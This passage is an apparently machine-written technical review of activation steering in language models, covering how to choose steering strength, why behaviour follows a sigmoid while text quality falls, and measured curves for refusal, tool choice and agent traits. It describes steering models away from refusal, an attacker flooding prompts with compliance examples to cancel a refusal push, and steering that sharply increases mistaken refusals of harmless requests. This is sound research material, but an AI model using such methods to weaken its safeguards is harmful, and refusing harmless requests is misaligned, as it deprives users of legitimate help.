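# Choosing steering strengths and operating thresholds for safety-relevant behaviour in language models

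## Steering strength and how it is measured

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. It shifts the numbers that pass between the model's layers in a chosen direction. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or less often, invent fewer facts and flatter users less. Whoever uses it must choose the size of the shift, called the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains that too small a shift fails to produce the behaviour and too large a shift ruins the output. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most published evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

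A developer whose chat model sometimes helps with harmful requests, such as requests for working malware, may want it to refuse them more often. The model must still answer harmless questions that look alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because refusing them (over-refusal) makes the product worse without making anyone safer.

### The steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer of the model computes something from it and adds the result back. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The values for one token at one layer form an activation, written h. If we picture h as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its norm is the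 length of the arrow.

To find a direction for a behaviour, the developer compares two sets of examples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate this with "code safety": they run safe prompts and malicious prompts through a model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v. For refusal, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 275 requests, each paired once with a refusing answer and once with a complying one, and averaged the differences between the two activations. Steering then adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream:

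h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A value of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes it in the opposite direction, towards compliance. The shift persists to the output because later layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it.

Besides the strength, the developer chooses the vector, the layer and the token positions. The vector depends on the negative side of the comparison, which may be text showing the opposite behaviour or arbitrary text. Raj's selection procedure chose layer 13 for refusal in three 32-layer models, and layer 18 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every token of the prompt, other researchers steer only the last one, and Raj steers from the start of the answer through every token the model writes. A strength of 2 on one token is a much smaller intervention than the same strength on three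 hundred, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing these other choices.

Addition shifts activations by the same amount for every input, whereas removing a direction subtracts from each activation its component along the steering vector v. The update is h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length one. The size of the edit therefore depends on how strongly the activation points along v, and with full removal the developer has no strength to choose.

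Clamping requires a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a direction and a level that varies from token to token. Clamping holds one feature at a chosen level regardless of the input, whereas α sets how far to move the activation from where it already is. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated clamping on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. An activation cap is similar, but it acts only when an activation crosses a limit in one direction.

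The operating point is the combination of strength, layer and token positions that the developer has chosen. The safe range is the set of strengths at which the target behaviour, the quality of the text and the side effects all meet limits stated in advance. In the example, the model must refuse enough harmful requests and few enough harmless ones. The strengths that meet these limits may lie in separate intervals, or there may be none. A threshold determines when the system acts at all. If a classifier gives each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1, and the system steers only when the score is above 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. The developer can change the threshold without changing the strength α.

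### Why raw coefficients do not carry over

A steering coefficient of 4 can't be interpreted without knowing how long the vector is and how large the activations are. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that activation norms in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, grow with depth, so the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. The differences between models are even larger. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model under the same protocol. The paper attributes the gap mainly to a difference in how the two sets of autoencoders scale their feature vectors, but this is hard to reconcile with its steering formula, which divides each vector by its length first. Under that formula, the coefficient is the length of the vector added to the activations,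 so the gap looks more like a difference in the size of the two models' activations.

The remedy is to express the push as a fraction of what it joins. Raj first rescales the vectors for different behaviours at a layer to a common length, m, and then estimates r, the average norm of the unsteered activations there. The relative strength, η, and the conversion back to a coefficient are:

η = |α| · m / r

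|α| = η · r / m

Suppose the refusal vector has length 20 and the activations at its layer have an average norm of 100. A coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 40, which is a relative strength of 0.4. If the refusal vector in a second model also has length 20 but the activations have an average norm of 400, the same coefficient gives a relative strength of only 0.1. To get back to 0.4, the developer needs a coefficient of 0.4 × 400 / 20 = 8.

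Comparing models without expressing steering strength relative to the activation norm can produce a false discovery. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much likelier the concept's words became. With raw coefficients, the effect grew steadily with model size across the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which a researcher might report as a scaling law. But the raw vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the models were steered at different relative strengths. Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the norm and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts. The remaining slope was +0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so the trend was not statistically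 significant, although a moderate one remains possible. Correcting any one of the units, the scoring metric or the choice of operating point was enough to remove the apparent scaling law.

Researchers disagree about whether relative strength is the right scale for comparing layers within a single model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers of one model by the absolute length of the push and keeps the relative measure for comparisons between models. Raj uses the relative measure for both. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives some support to using absolute length within a model. It reports that the force of a given coefficient scales with the activation norm, which in a model with 2 billion parameters was about 188 at layer 24 and about 75 at layer 22. The same grid of coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, where the text stopped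 being readable and relevant. If force did scale with the norm in this way, the relative strength was the same at both layers and the outcomes still differed, so matching relative strengths does not make two layers equally sensitive.

### A fraction of what?

"Relative strength 0.5" is still ambiguous, because researchers divide by different quantities. Raj divides by the average norm at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each activation's own norm instead:

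h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here the size of the steering push varies from token to token, and the paper sweeps α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some of the methods it compares rotate the activation or blend it with an edited copy, so their settings are angles and mixing weights, which cannot be converted into a relative strength of this kind.

A third option is to divide the length of the push by a natural contrast, which is the distance between the model's ordinary activations for two kinds of input. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers how a vision-language model assesses hazards, gives the reason for preferring this option. At the relevant layers, the activation norms averaged about 244 to 391, while the steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as a full activation would have been roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper predicts that it would produce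 degenerate text rather than a graded change in behaviour.

The choice of denominator can thus change the reported strength severalfold. Half the activation norm equals about three and a half natural contrasts with the proportions in *FearCaut-Qwen*, and between two and four with those that Wu and colleagues measured in Qwen3. A developer who takes "0.5" from one paper and applies it with another paper's denominator may steer too strongly or too weakly by the same factor.

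### A dose that never acted

The effects of choosing the wrong scale are clearest in a medical experiment. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, built steering vectors for 17 broad categories of disease from hospital discharge notes. They then had models write a diagnosis for each of 1,624 other notes, adding the vector for the patient's true category at every generated token. They counted how often the diagnosis fell in the right category. As a control, they repeated this with random directions.

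The natural contrast between categories had a median length of 18.1 at the steered layer of Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. An absolute dose that steered the Qwen model was about 0.02 of the contrast in Gemma, where it changed 13 of the 1,624 answers. The random control changed 12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then set the dose at 0.55 of Gemma's own contrast, a push of about 367 units. The same fraction in the Qwen model is about 10 units. At this dose, the number of discordant answers in Gemma rose from 13 to 118, and the share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.2 percentage points. The true category's vector did better than a random direction, which did better than the vector for a wrong category. The accuracy gain is tentative, since its p-value of 0.080 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the increase in discordant answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

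The first dose hardly changed Gemma's output, so a reader who saw only the accuracy at that dose could have concluded that the model has no usable direction for these diseases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend stating the dose as a fraction of the model's own contrast and reporting the number of changed answers beside every effect.

The same check suits the refusal example. Suppose a developer reuses a coefficient from another model and the refusal rate doesn't change. Before giving up on the vector, the developer should count how many answers changed at all, then repeat the run and the count with a random vector of equal length. If both counts are tiny and about equal, the test is no evidence against the vector. The counts are informative only if random sampling is off or its seed is fixed, because otherwise answers differ between runs even without steering.

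A flat result can also have other causes. Raj chose steering strengths for refusal using questions with two possible answers, then had the four models respond freely to 24 prompts and another model score the responses for refusal from 0 to 4. Steering towards refusal did not raise the average score, which was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. Steering away from refusal lowered the score to 2.25, so the vector evidently had some effect. A developer who relied on the two-choice test would have expected more refusals than the models produced.

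### Half the norm as a first guess

One rule of thumb is that the useful steering strength is about half the typical activation norm. The evidence for it covers only one concept, the Eiffel Tower, in one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experiment imitated Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of a model steered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation. The steering vector came from one sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 15, where activations have a norm of roughly 15. The coefficient sweep used 50 prompts, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently.

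At low strengths, steering had no visible effect. Around half the norm, the model began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the output degenerated into repeated letters. Even the best coefficient gave mediocre results on a further 400 prompts, averaging 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which any low score pulls down, was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model that was simply told to mention the tower. Half the norm was therefore the best compromise available for that feature, but it would have failed any strict limit on text quality.

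Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a similar strength in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steering the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.5 of the average activation norm while it chose between pairs of activities. Applying a "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and a "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This result, from a developer's research experiment with no live traffic, shows that a strength of 0.5 can move a large model's choices. It is weak support for the rule, however, because the researchers steered several middle layers at once and read each choice from the model's preference between the letters A and B, so the test could not reveal damage to longer text.

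For the developer in the refusal example, half the norm is a reasonable midpoint for a first sweep, provided that the sweep covers many prompts, because the same coefficient can affect different prompts differently. With the Eiffel Tower feature at a coefficient of 8, the Llama model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but showed no obvious effect when asked for business ideas. At 11, it produced gibberish in response to the first question and clearly mentioned the tower in response to the second.

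## Why a behaviour rises with strength and text quality falls

In the Eiffel Tower sweep, the model began to mention the tower at about the coefficient where its fluency dropped. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for why the two changes occur together. They derive the effect of the steering strength α in a simplified language model, then check whether real models show similar curves. Their theory covers the probability of a single next token, the probability of a group of tokens that express a concept, and the model's average error in predicting ordinary text.

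### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens, and each token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. The paper's example has nine tokens in three concepts (lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters). Each context, meaning the text that precedes the next token, contains tokens from only one concept, although the next token may belong to another. The probability of a next token depends only on the context's concept, and is highest when the token belongs to that concept. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

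The network stores one activation, h, for each context and multiplies it by a matrix called the decoder, which gives every token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network has no attention or other layers between the steered activation and the output.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. A toy model they trained came very close to this, with a loss of 1.3318 against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317. They consider the assumption reasonable for large models too, because large models memorise much of their training data. This is weaker evidence than the toy result, since a model can memorise many passages and still misjudge the frequencies elsewhere.

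### How steering reweights each token

The steering vector v is again a difference of averages: the average activation over "positive" contexts from the target concept minus the average over "negative" contexts from outside it. Because the decoder is linear, adding αv to the activation changes each token's logit by α times a fixed amount, which is the token's average logit after positive contexts minus its average logit after negative contexts.

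Under perfect training, a logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, and the constant cancels in the softmax. This leaves one number for each token z:

M(z) = average of log p(z) over positive contexts − average of log p(z) over negative contexts

The paper calls M(z) the log-odds, though strictly it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. A token with an M of 2 is typically e² (about 7.4) times as likely after positive contexts as after negative ones. Tokens in the target concept always have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below.

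Adding to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the softmax rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

The negative contexts determine which tokens steering suppresses directly. In the simplified model, a token outside the target concept has a negative M only if its concept appears in the negative contexts. If a developer contrasts refusals with complying answers, words associated with compliance get a negative M, while words from unrelated concepts get zero. If the negative contexts are random text, the suppression spreads over many concepts.

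### A worked example

Suppose a model has received a request for malware and can begin its answer with one of three words: "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "Sure". The first two belong to the target concept, refusal. In this invented example, their unsteered probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and their values of M are 2, 1 and −0.5.

At α = 1, the formula multiplies 0.05 by e², 0.15 by e and 0.80 by e^−0.5, which gives 0.369, 0.408 and 0.485. These sum to 1.262, and dividing each by that sum gives the second row of the table. The last two columns show the exact increase in loss and an approximation explained below.

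| α | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Refusal in total | Loss increase | 0.26α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Steering towards refusal eventually makes the refusal word "Unfortunately" less likely. Its probability peaks at 0.34 when α is about 1.3 and then falls, because "Sorry" has a larger M and takes a growing share of the probability.

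A token gains probability as long as its M exceeds the average M of the model's current predictions. Stronger steering favours tokens with high M, which raises that average, so more and more tokens fall below it and start to lose probability. Over the full range of α, including negative values, the tokens with the highest M only rise, those with the lowest M only fall, and all the others rise and then fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful middle range, in which the target concept is already the most likely but the model still chooses among many words.

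### Why the whole concept follows a sigmoid

The refusal words together behave more simply than either does alone. Their total probability only rises, slowly at first if it starts near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches one. The reason is in its rate of change. If F is the total probability of the concept, then

dF/dα = F × (1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

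If the gap between the averages is constant, this equation gives the S-shaped logistic curve. In the example, the gap starts at 1.75 and approaches 2.5 as "Sorry" displaces "Unfortunately", so the curve is slightly distorted. The target concept's probability cannot fall in this model because its gap is always positive.

As steering strength grows in either direction, the probability of any concept with neither the highest nor the lowest M falls to zero. This limit, from the paper's theorem, contradicts the paper's commentary, which has the probability returning to its unsteered value.

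A separate derivation leads to nearly the same curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona that it might adopt. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the belief before any evidence. If N is the number of examples, their equation is

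log-odds of the behaviour = aα + b + γN^κ

where a, b, γ and κ are constants fitted to the data and κ is below one, so each further example counts for less. A straight line in log-odds becomes a sigmoid in probability. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain statements, including ones typical of psychopathy and narcissism. Predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas.

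The agreement is good evidence for the sigmoid within a limited range. It held for strengths from −3 to 3 on three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 on the other two, but broke down when steering became too strong. The equation also fits averages over many questions better than individual responses. Steering had no clear effect in at least one other model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

### Why the cost starts small

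Cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises, is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. An increase of 0.38, as at α = 1 in the example, means that the model typically gives the actual next token about 68% of its former probability.

A perfectly trained model already has the lowest loss it can reach, so α = 0 is the bottom of a valley, and the ground at the bottom is level. A small step in either direction costs almost nothing, and the cost grows with the square of the step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive how steep the valley is:

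increase in loss ≈ ½ × Var(M) × α²

Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's unsteered predictions, averaged over all contexts. In the example, the average of M is −0.15 and the average of M² is 0.55, so the variance is 0.55 − 0.0225 = 0.5275 and the loss in text quality is about 0.26α². This loss is small when the steering vector treats all likely tokens nearly alike, and it grows as the vector separates them more sharply.

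The behaviour, by contrast, responds in proportion to α from the start. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.1 increases the probability of refusal by 3.0 percentage points and the loss by 0.0028. At α = 0.2, the increase in refusal has roughly doubled, to 6.3 points, while the increase in loss has roughly quadrupled, to 0.0115. Weak steering therefore adds little loss for the refusal it gains, and each further increase in α gives a worse tradeoff. The approximation soon underestimates the added loss, which at α = 1 is almost 50% larger than the formula gives.

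Wolf, Wies and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast with a different theoretical argument, in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024). Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau's claim to the first theoretical analysis of steering strength therefore needs qualifying. Wolf and colleagues measured quality as the probability of a correct answer. In their theory, steering towards harmlessness acts as random noise on an unrelated question, making some wrong answers more likely and others less likely. These effects cancel to first order, leaving a loss that grows with the square of the strength. Their guaranteed minimum for the desired behaviour follows a tanh curve, which is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

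To test this, Wolf and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version along directions for harmfulness and racism. At a coefficient of 2.5, the average behaviour score changed sign on every behaviour tested, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell only moderately. Scores on a programming test also peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola. These tests count correct answers, so they support the shape of the quality curve without relying on cross-entropy.

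### Why the loss later levels off

The simplified model wrongly predicts that loss keeps growing under very strong steering, eventually linearly, by 2.15 per unit of α in the example. It omits a step in real transformers, which normalise the activation to a standard size before computing the logits. Their output therefore depends almost entirely on the activation's direction, not its length.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and a steering vector at right angles to it has length 20. Ignoring the later layers, a coefficient of 5 turns the activation 45 degrees towards the steering vector. A coefficient of 50 turns it 84 degrees and a coefficient of 200 turns it 89, so the last fourfold increase barely changes its direction. The later layers add their own contributions, but each layer normalises its input, so those contributions stay bounded while αv keeps growing.

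In the limit of high steering strength, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the normalised steering vector alone. The loss levels off because the model makes the same prediction after every prompt, and steering harder can't make that prediction much worse. A flat stretch of the loss curve at high strength is therefore a sign of collapse, where steered output is degenerate.

In the simplified model, the concept's probability approaches one as strength increases. Normalisation also changes this result, because in a transformer it makes the logits settle at finite values, and the concept's final probability then depends on which tokens the steering vector promotes. If those include punctuation, the concept's probability can fall at high strength.

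An activation's length may still matter in the layers before the final normalisation. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* separates steering's effect on an activation's angle from its effect on the activation's length. In its experiments, the angle carried most of the information about a concept, but the length also had an effect, and the post proposes setting the two separately.

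*Why Steering Works* (2026) instead assumes that training concentrates activations in a typical region that the later layers can handle, and that strong steering damages text by pushing them out of it. On this view, quality falls mainly once the activations leave the region. In the simplified model, which has no such region, the reweighting of tokens alone raises the loss from the smallest α onwards. The two accounts are compatible, and they are hard to tell apart at low strength, where both predict little damage. The typical-region account better explains broken text, because later layers that receive unfamiliar activations may produce almost anything. But *Why Steering Works* represents the decline with a simple decay factor and does not specify the region's shape, so its account is less fully derived than the reweighting theory.

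### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven open-weight models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and on twelve concepts. The concepts included character traits, such as "evil", "joy", "lying" and "sycophancy", and topics, such as "math" and "medical". To build each vector, they had a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, write 500 texts that expressed the concept. The negative texts either expressed the concept's opposite or came from the model to be steered, given an empty prompt.

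For single tokens, the researchers took the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and traced each one's probability back to α = 0. As α increased, most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. With "evil", the dominant tokens included "terror" and "murderous". This selection leaves out the many tokens that had already faded by α = 200, so it is a narrow test of a claim about nearly the whole vocabulary. The theory also failed to identify the dominant tokens when the researchers steered intermediate layers. Those tokens did not generally have the most extreme M, although they did at the last layer. This limits the theory's practical use, since developers usually steer middle layers.

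For the probability of a concept, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each of the 384 completions expressed the concept. Most curves were roughly sigmoid, but the paper's appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". The exceptions had several causes:

- When the researchers steered early layers, the curves were erratic and the favoured tokens were often unrelated to the concept.
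- Llama 2 gave less consistent curves than the other models, and "lying" gave less clean ones than "joy".
- In some layers and over some range of strengths, a full stop or a dash became the likeliest token, and the output degenerated before the concept could dominate.
- Gemma 3 1B, steered towards "evil", gave a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.

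The last case is a measurement error, but the others are real departures from the theory. Other researchers have measured curves with sharper irregularities. Even the clean sigmoids do not show that a model expressed the concept in usable text, because the judge's original instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A completion that repeated "murderous" fifty times would count as a success.

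The prediction about loss was the best supported. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss was lowest near a steering strength (α) of 0, rose as α moved in either direction, and levelled off at high strength. Steering towards "evil" also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Prompts that mix concepts

Real prompts usually combine several concepts. A request for help with a computer virus may involve programming, crime and urgency. In the simplified model, M is the same for every context, so a prompt affects the outcome only through its starting probabilities. Differences in these probabilities are enough to make prompts respond differently to steering. If the starting probabilities in the refusal example are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96, refusal begins at 0.04 instead of 0.20 and reaches 0.21, 0.68 and 0.96 at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. This prompt needs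 almost one more unit of α than the original example to reach the same refusal rate.

In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, examples in the prompt produce a similar shift. Their fitted model predicted how many examples would tip Llama into a persona at a given steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed tipping points. If the effects of examples and steering also add together for refusal, an attacker who fills a long prompt with examples of compliance can cancel a fixed push towards refusing. A developer who calibrates on short prompts would not see this.

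Prompts may differ by more than such shifts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that concepts overlap inside real activations, so the same steering vector readily activates a concept in one sample and suppresses or delays it in another, even when the vector points in the right direction. The paper reports supporting evidence from 100 concepts and several models. In the terms of the simpler theory, M would then vary from prompt to prompt. A developer could not predict the response to steering from the unsteered probability of refusal alone, and so could not use it to work out the strength needed, as they could if the shifts were the only difference between prompts.

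### Concepts that are not word lists

Treating a concept as a list of words works tolerably for refusal, because the opening words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. It works less well for telling appropriate refusals from mistaken ones, which is what the developer in the refusal example cares about. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the right answer to a request for malware but the wrong answer to a question about a frozen process. No set of tokens can separate these cases, because whether the answer is right depends on the request.

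von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, ran into this problem. They defined "appropriateness" as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones, and trained simple classifiers to detect it from the activations of Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In the late layers of the Llama chat model, the best type of classifier was right about 90% of the time. Yet steering along the detected directions failed to make the models more appropriate, and the effect became confused with plain compliance. The same researchers had reported the tanh-shaped concept curves and quadratic losses that the theory of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau sets out to explain, so the failure comes from work that otherwise supports it. For the developer, it means that a rising refusal curve is no evidence of better judgement about what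 to refuse.

Word lists are also a problem because the theory describes a single next token, while a judge reads a whole answer. If each token in a 100-token answer has an independent 1% chance of being a concept word, about 63% of answers will contain at least one. At 3% per token, about 95% will. A judge that accepts any such word will therefore produce a nearly saturated curve while the concept is still rare at each step. In real text, tokens also depend on one another because each one becomes part of the context for the next. The sigmoids for next tokens and whole answers are therefore different, and a strength chosen from one will not suit the other.

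### Loss on ordinary text as a measure of quality

Cross-entropy is mathematically convenient, but it counts part of the intended effect as damage. In the refusal example, the training data contain "Sure" 80% of the time after a request for malware. A model that refuses more often predicts those data less well, so its loss rises even if every answer it writes is fluent and correct. Cross-entropy can also miss damage. The model predicts the next word of human-written text and never continues from its own mistakes, so a tendency to repeat itself may barely raise the loss.

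The claim that steering always worsens the loss also depends on perfect training. In the derivation by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the linear term disappears only because the unsteered model matches the data. If a model's predictions differ from the data, the loss may not be lowest exactly at α = 0, and a small push in one direction could lower it slightly. In their experiments, the loss curves were U-shaped around zero for instruction-tuned models too, so any such offset seems to be small on web text.

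*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cross-entropy of steered answers, meaning how improbable they were to the unsteered model, which had a system prompt telling it to behave well. For two of the three steering methods compared, cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength, so moderate steering improved the text by this measure. The third method, a fixed-coefficient push, showed the same pattern for compassion, but for honesty its cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients. With this method, answers steered towards compassion also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the coefficient reached 4.

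Cross-entropy on web text can still show when steering has begun to distort the model's predictions in general. Taimeskhanov and colleagues include a limit on it in the two-step selection strategy they draw from their theory. In the refusal example, though, a developer would also have to check whether the answers to harmless questions are still correct and complete, because neither the loss nor the judge's count of concept words measures this.

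## Response curves with peaks, cliffs and reversals

In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, stronger steering always makes the target concept more likely. Curves measured in generated text are less regular. Some rise to a maximum and stay there up to the highest strength tested, while others rise to a single peak and then fall. Steering can also suppress the model's usual behaviour without replacing it. The least expected shape is a reversal, where a middle range of strengths gives worse results than both lower and higher ones.

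### A plateau in tool choice

Steering can change which tool a language model calls, such as a calculator or a weather service. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. Their steering vector is the average for the desired tool minus the average for the tool the request needs. With this vector, a model asked about the weather in Tokyo runs a web search instead of calling the weather service.

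Steering was tested at six strengths from 0.3 to 3 on 20 pairs of tools per model. In all eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, it never produced the target call at 0.3 and always produced it at 1, 2 and 3. Most of the rise came between 0.5, where success ranged from 0 to 50%, and 0.7, where it ranged from 85 to 100%. A jump in this range makes sense, because a strength of 0.5 adds half the difference between the two tools' average activations, which moves a typical request midway between them. For a single request, the activation moved smoothly towards the target tool as the strength grew, but the call switched abruptly at one point, which varied with the pair and the model.

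The plateau probably lasts because the intervention is brief. In their main set-up, the researchers steer the last layer at the last token of the prompt, which changes only the first token of the answer. The model writes the rest without steering, so excessive strength has little chance to damage the text. Applying the same strengths to every generated token could give a very different curve.

Twenty pairs is also a small sample, since 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. One model, Gemma 3 4B without instruction tuning, did decline, from 80% at a strength of 1 to 65% at 3, but that is a difference of only three pairs. A stricter test used 210 pairs at a strength of 0.7 and required the full name of the target tool. The eight models succeeded on 56 to 78% of those pairs. Four of the tools had names beginning with the same token, so changing the first token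 could not switch the model between them.

### Behaviours with a single peak

Most behaviours have to persist through a whole answer, and their response curves usually turn downwards. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, personas such as pirates, imitations of public figures, formatting habits and misaligned behaviours such as deception. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for expression of the trait, coherence and relevance.

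Trait expression typically rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high coefficients. The trait score probably peaks because the judge rated whole answers, and an unreadable answer expresses little of the trait. If so, the peak is where damage to the text begins to outweigh further gains in the trait, and coherence has already dropped by then. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the researchers instead told a model to adopt the behaviour.

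A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, gained from stronger steering instead. This is plausible for a habit such as double spacing, which a model can keep up while writing nonsense. The paper is less clear about which behaviours steer best. In its strength sweep, personas and formatting have the highest peaks, but in its comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1. Bas and Novak also left out answers that the judge declined to score, which may have removed some of the worst text. The evidence therefore supports the general shape of the curves better than it supports the ranking.

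The position of the peak also depends on how the developer built the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples peaked at lower coefficients than vectors made from many. Bas and Novak attribute this to the greater stability of larger samples. But the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, so part of the shift may come from the vector being shorter and giving a smaller push at the same coefficient.

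Refusal can also rise to a single peak and then fall as steering strength increases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered two Qwen3 models with one refusal feature each. Across three sets of prompts, refusal of unsafe requests peaked at raw coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell to nearly zero at higher coefficients.

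Steering also increased refusals of harmless requests. One of the three sets was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which were chosen to sound alarming. In the 4-billion-parameter model, steering raised refusals of the unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95.0% and refusals of the safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. That is 53 more correct refusals and 121 more mistaken ones. Steering had a smaller effect on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it added more correct refusals (33) than mistaken ones (13). Comparing only the height of the peaks would therefore favour the 4-billion-parameter model, despite its larger increase in mistaken refusals.

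The fall to nearly zero is harder to interpret because He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That method doesn't distinguish a model that explains how to write malware from one that writes gibberish. Steering the larger model with a random feature cut its refusals of unsafe XSTest requests from 68.5% to 2.3%, which the researchers take as a sign of general disruption. Someone would have to assess the answers themselves to know whether the model was giving harmful help or had stopped giving useful answers.

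### Suppression and reversal in an agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found three types of response to steering in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap gave the model 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Five steering vectors targeted autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference.

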